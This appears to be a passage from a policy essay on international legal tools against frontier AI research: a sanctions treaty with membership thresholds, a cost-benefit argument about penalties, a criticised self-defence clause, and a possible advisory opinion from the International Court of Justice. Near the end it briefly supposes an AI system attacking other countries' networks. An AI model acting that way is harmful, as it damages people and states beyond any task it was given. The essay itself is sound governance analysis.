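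If exposed states acted together, the host state could not easily single out one country to punish, which would deal with part of the problem that Canada and the Netherlands had. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 similarly banned trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and every UN member eventually joined. But the United States supported that treaty from the start, and the chemical companies were developing substitutes.

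The AI treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. On rough figures for 2024, the 20 countries that first backed the leaders' appeal have about 15% of the output but only 6% of the people. With the rest of the EU, they would have almost a quarter of the output but only about 9% of the people. To reach the population threshold, the coalition would need India, or several countries the size of Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria. India and Brazil both voted in November for the Russian draft that the EU opposed, so recruiting them would probably require a better offer on access to technology.

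The treaty's designers concede that waiting would also make the penalties less effective. Suppose isolation would cost a host state $2 trillion a year, and its leaders see a 20% chance that continuing the research will bring a decisive advantage worth $50 trillion, for an expected gain of $10 trillion. If they thought they were ten years from the goal, the penalties would cost $20 trillion, so they would have reason to negotiate. If they thought they were two years away, the penalties would cost only $4 trillion, and they would carry on. METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic makes the shorter timeline more plausible than it was a year ago.

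In extreme cases, the treaty would let members treat dangerous AI research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. This is the weakest part of the plan. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments extend this to an imminent attack, but a training run that might go wrong is neither. Treaty members also cannot agree among themselves to waive the Charter's ban on using force against a country outside the treaty. Both leading host states have nuclear weapons, so attacking their data centres could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

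The designers want to stop the development of superintelligence altogether, which goes far beyond having a say in it. A coalition with a more modest aim could keep the same structure but impose mild penalties on host states that fail to notify or consult. Host states would find it easy to comply, and members would be more likely to carry out their threats.

### An opinion from the International Court of Justice

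An exposed state could not simply sue the United States or China at the International Court of Justice. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China has no such acceptance in force. But the UN General Assembly can ask the Court for an advisory opinion without any particular state's consent. Vanuatu, which has about 330,000 people, led the campaign for the Court's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change.

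A request may already have enough votes to pass. In December 1994, the Assembly voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask the Court whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. The 79 countries that supported the Russian draft in November could have passed a similar request over 57 opponents. But they might not all support a request about AI self-improvement, because China would be among the countries under scrutiny.

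The Court took 19 months to answer the question on nuclear weapons and almost 28 months to answer the one on climate. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about 27-fold in 19 months and more than 100-fold in 28. An opinion would come too late for the developer's July run, but it could settle questions that will still matter afterwards: whether the no-harm rule covers software, and whether a host state must assess the risk to other countries before it lets a company hand over its research.

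Host states could ignore the answer. In the nuclear case, the judges held unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the nuclear powers kept their weapons. An opinion can still add to other pressure over time. In 2019, the Court advised that Britain should end its rule of the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean as quickly as possible. Britain rejected the opinion at first, but in May 2025 it signed a treaty to hand the islands to Mauritius.

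Asking the Court also carries a risk, because the judges could hold that the no-harm rule covers only physical pollution, and host states could then cite that answer for decades. Exposed states could reduce that risk by asking a narrower question, such as whether a government must warn other countries once it knows that an AI system under its jurisdiction is attacking their networks. *Corfu Channel* gives the Court good grounds to answer yes, but that answer would not require governments to give advance notice of training runs.
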